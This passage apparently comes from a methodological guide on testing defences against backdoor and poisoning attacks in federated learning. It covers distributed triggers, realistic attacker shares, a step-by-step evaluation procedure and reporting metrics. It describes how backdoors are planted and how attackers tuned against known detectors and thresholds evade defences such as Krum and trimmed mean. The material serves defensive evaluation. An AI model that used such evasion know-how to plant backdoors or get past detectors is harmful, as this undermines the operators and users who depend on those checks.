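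Detecting most malicious updates did not always prevent damage. Multi-Krum caught 82% of the malicious updates from IBA, an attack that optimises its trigger, yet the trigger worked in 100% of attempts. This is partly because the trigger already worked in up to 60% of attempts before the model was poisoned. A tampering detector cannot prevent those successes, so a tester should first measure how often a trigger works on a clean model.

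### Separating a better attack from more attackers

In a distributed backdoor attack, the attackers divide the trigger among themselves. If the trigger consists of four short bars, four attackers each train on one bar, and the merged model responds to all four together. Earlier papers reported that this works better than one attacker using the complete trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, point out that this comparison changes the number of attackers as well as dividing the trigger.

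They added the missing comparison, four attackers who all use the complete trigger, in a study of 875 paired training runs. Adding attackers increased the backdoor's success in every repetition, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Dividing the trigger among the same attackers changed success by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when training could be tuned equally for both versions. In a partial replication of the original experiment, the success of one attacker who submitted four times was within 6.1 points of that of four attackers with the complete trigger. Testers comparing two attacks should therefore keep the number of malicious submissions equal.

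The result also depended on the position of the bars. On CIFAR-10, with the bars close together as in the original attack, the divided backdoor's success rate after 100 rounds without tampering was 9.6 percentage points lower than the complete one's. It was 16.6 points higher when the bars were in the four corners of the picture. After Neural Cleanse, a method that reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it, the corner version still worked in 58.4% of attempts, compared with 35.4% for the complete trigger.

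Models trained on separate bars responded to their best single bar about 86% as often as to the complete trigger, compared with 19% for models trained on the complete trigger. A test that applies only the complete trigger could therefore miss a bar that still works. Lian and colleagues examined 15 papers that used the attack for comparison, and none had tested single pieces. In their own repair experiments, no single piece kept working after the complete trigger had failed, but they tested only patches on images.

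### How many attackers to assume

Researchers often assume that 20% of participants are malicious. That means one dishonest member in a group of five hospitals, but an attacker who controls 60,000 phones when 300,000 phones train the model.

Shejwalkar and colleagues raised this objection in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021). They concluded that simple defences that need little computation make federated learning highly robust if the number of attackers is realistic. Plain averaging was less safe in their experiments. On three datasets, the attack did some damage even when only 0.01% of participants were malicious. Khan and colleagues later tested plain averaging on posts by 342,477 users of the programming website Stack Overflow and found that small shares of attackers did no damage. They report the harmless share as below 5% in one part of their paper and below 2% in another.

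This later result supports the objection but isn't independent confirmation, because Shejwalkar worked on both studies. It also covers only one attack, which aims to lower overall accuracy. Backdoors may need fewer attackers. BackFed doesn't show whether they do, because its language tests also assume 10% attackers, or about 8,300 of the 83,293 Reddit authors in one dataset.

The cost argument fails where an attacker can rent machines or register accounts cheaply. The SENTINEL paper quotes $1.21 an hour for a participant's machine, so a quarter of a 128-machine network would cost about $39 an hour. An operator should therefore estimate the cost of joining many times, and test the detector at several attacker shares around what an attacker could afford. For a hospital group, it is sensible to test with one and two dishonest members. For a phone network with registered devices, testing shares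 between 0.01% and 1% is more informative than testing 20%.

The share of attackers in a round can also differ from their share of registered participants. With 10 attackers among 100 participants and ten picked at random per round, 33% of rounds contain no attacker and 6% contain three or more. In the Stack Overflow test, the coordinator picked 50 users in each of 1,500 rounds, so the average user took part 0.22 times. Detectors that need a history for each participant, such as FLDetector, cannot work there.

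### A test procedure

1. **Check the test itself.** Run each attack without a detector to see whether it does any harm. Then switch the detector on with a threshold so high that it can flag nobody, and confirm that training gives the same result as without it. Lian and colleagues found that their first program handled some of the model's internal statistics wrongly, which spoiled all their CIFAR-10 runs with defences, and they had to repeat them.

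2. **Run the detector without attackers.** Use runs as long as the real one and count the flags for each participant. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 independent honest submissions without a single flag. Repeated submissions from one participant are not independent, so the test also needs many participants.

3. **Vary how uneven the data are.** Raj P V and colleagues find that most studies use a single setting, usually a simple difference in how often each class occurs. A better test has at least three levels of unevenness, varies the amount of data as well as the classes, and changes some participants' data during the run. It should include data with a natural division, such as FEMNIST. Khan and colleagues show that one popular way of dividing data artificially gives all participants almost equal amounts, unlike real data.

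4. **Let attackers know the detector.** Give the person who designs the attack the detector's code and thresholds, and as much time for tuning as the detector's developer had. The previous section described how seven defences failed against such attackers. Simple attacks still belong in the test, because a detector tuned against clever ones may miss them.

5. **Vary the timing.** Start tampering in the first round, halfway through and near the end, and include both continuous and occasional attacks. In BackFed's CIFAR-10 tests, the trimmed mean limited a backdoor to 0.8% success when attackers sent greatly enlarged updates in a single round, but not when they spread normal-sized ones over 300 rounds (82.6%). For Krum the order was reversed, with 75.8% and 5.1%. Occasional attacks also test the rules for bans. Under SENTINEL's strike rules, for example, someone who tampers once every 101 steps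 never has more than one strike.

6. **Inject hardware faults.** Flip bits during the calculations of honest participants, some only once and others repeatedly on the same machine. Record whether the detector notices the fault, and whether the operator's procedure then replaces the machine or bans its owner.

7. **Repeat everything with new random seeds.** Fix all thresholds beforehand, and leave out any seed used to choose them. Compare detectors on the same data with the same participants picked in each round. If all of five paired runs favour one detector, chance alone would still produce such agreement 6.25% of the time. With six runs, the figure is 3.1%. Each run's result should appear in the report, because backdoors often either work or fail completely. Success rates of 95%, 96%, 94%, 2% and 3% have an average of 58%, which describes none of the five runs.

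### What to report together

Suppose that 10 of 100 participants are malicious and that 5 of the 90 honest ones are hospitals that hold all the examples of a rare disease. A detector flags all ten attackers, four of the five hospitals and no one else. Its recall is 100%, its precision 71% and its false positive rate 4.4%, yet it has excluded 80% of the participants with data on the disease. Testers would see this only if they counted false positives separately for those hospitals.

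Overall accuracy can hide the loss in the same way. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the training images from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68% because the untouched class dominated the result, but the average accuracy per class was 52%.

A usable test report therefore gives the following figures side by side, for every attack and every level of unevenness:

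| Measure | How to state it |
|---|---|
| Precision and recall | With the share of attackers in the test |
| False positive rate | From runs without attackers, per submission and per participant |
| Detection delay | In rounds, with the number of attackers never caught |
| Harm to the model | Accuracy and backdoor success, compared with a run without attackers and with an attack on an undefended model; for backdoors, also after a further period without tampering |
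| Harm to honest participants | How many the detector excluded, who they were, and the model's accuracy on each participant's data |

### Evidence from working systems

Khan and colleagues say that Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the credit-risk models of the Chinese bank WeBank use federated learning. But their own experiments, like those of Dao and Lian and their colleagues, are simulations on public datasets. Simulations cannot show how many real participants tamper, or what happens over months of operation to honest participants whom a detector wrongly excludes.

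Field evidence is stronger for hardware faults than for malicious participants. ByteDance has published figures on hardware faults from production clusters, although nobody can count the faults its system missed. For malicious participants, SENTINEL's run on rented machines comes closer to real conditions than a simulation, but it measured recall against attacks the researchers had planned.

An operator can gather some of the missing evidence by running the detector on the live system for a trial period without acting on its flags. If it flags 2% of submissions and attackers are rare, the false positive rate cannot be much higher than 2%. Measuring recall requires planted attacks, which the coordinator should run on a separate copy of the model to avoid damaging the real one.
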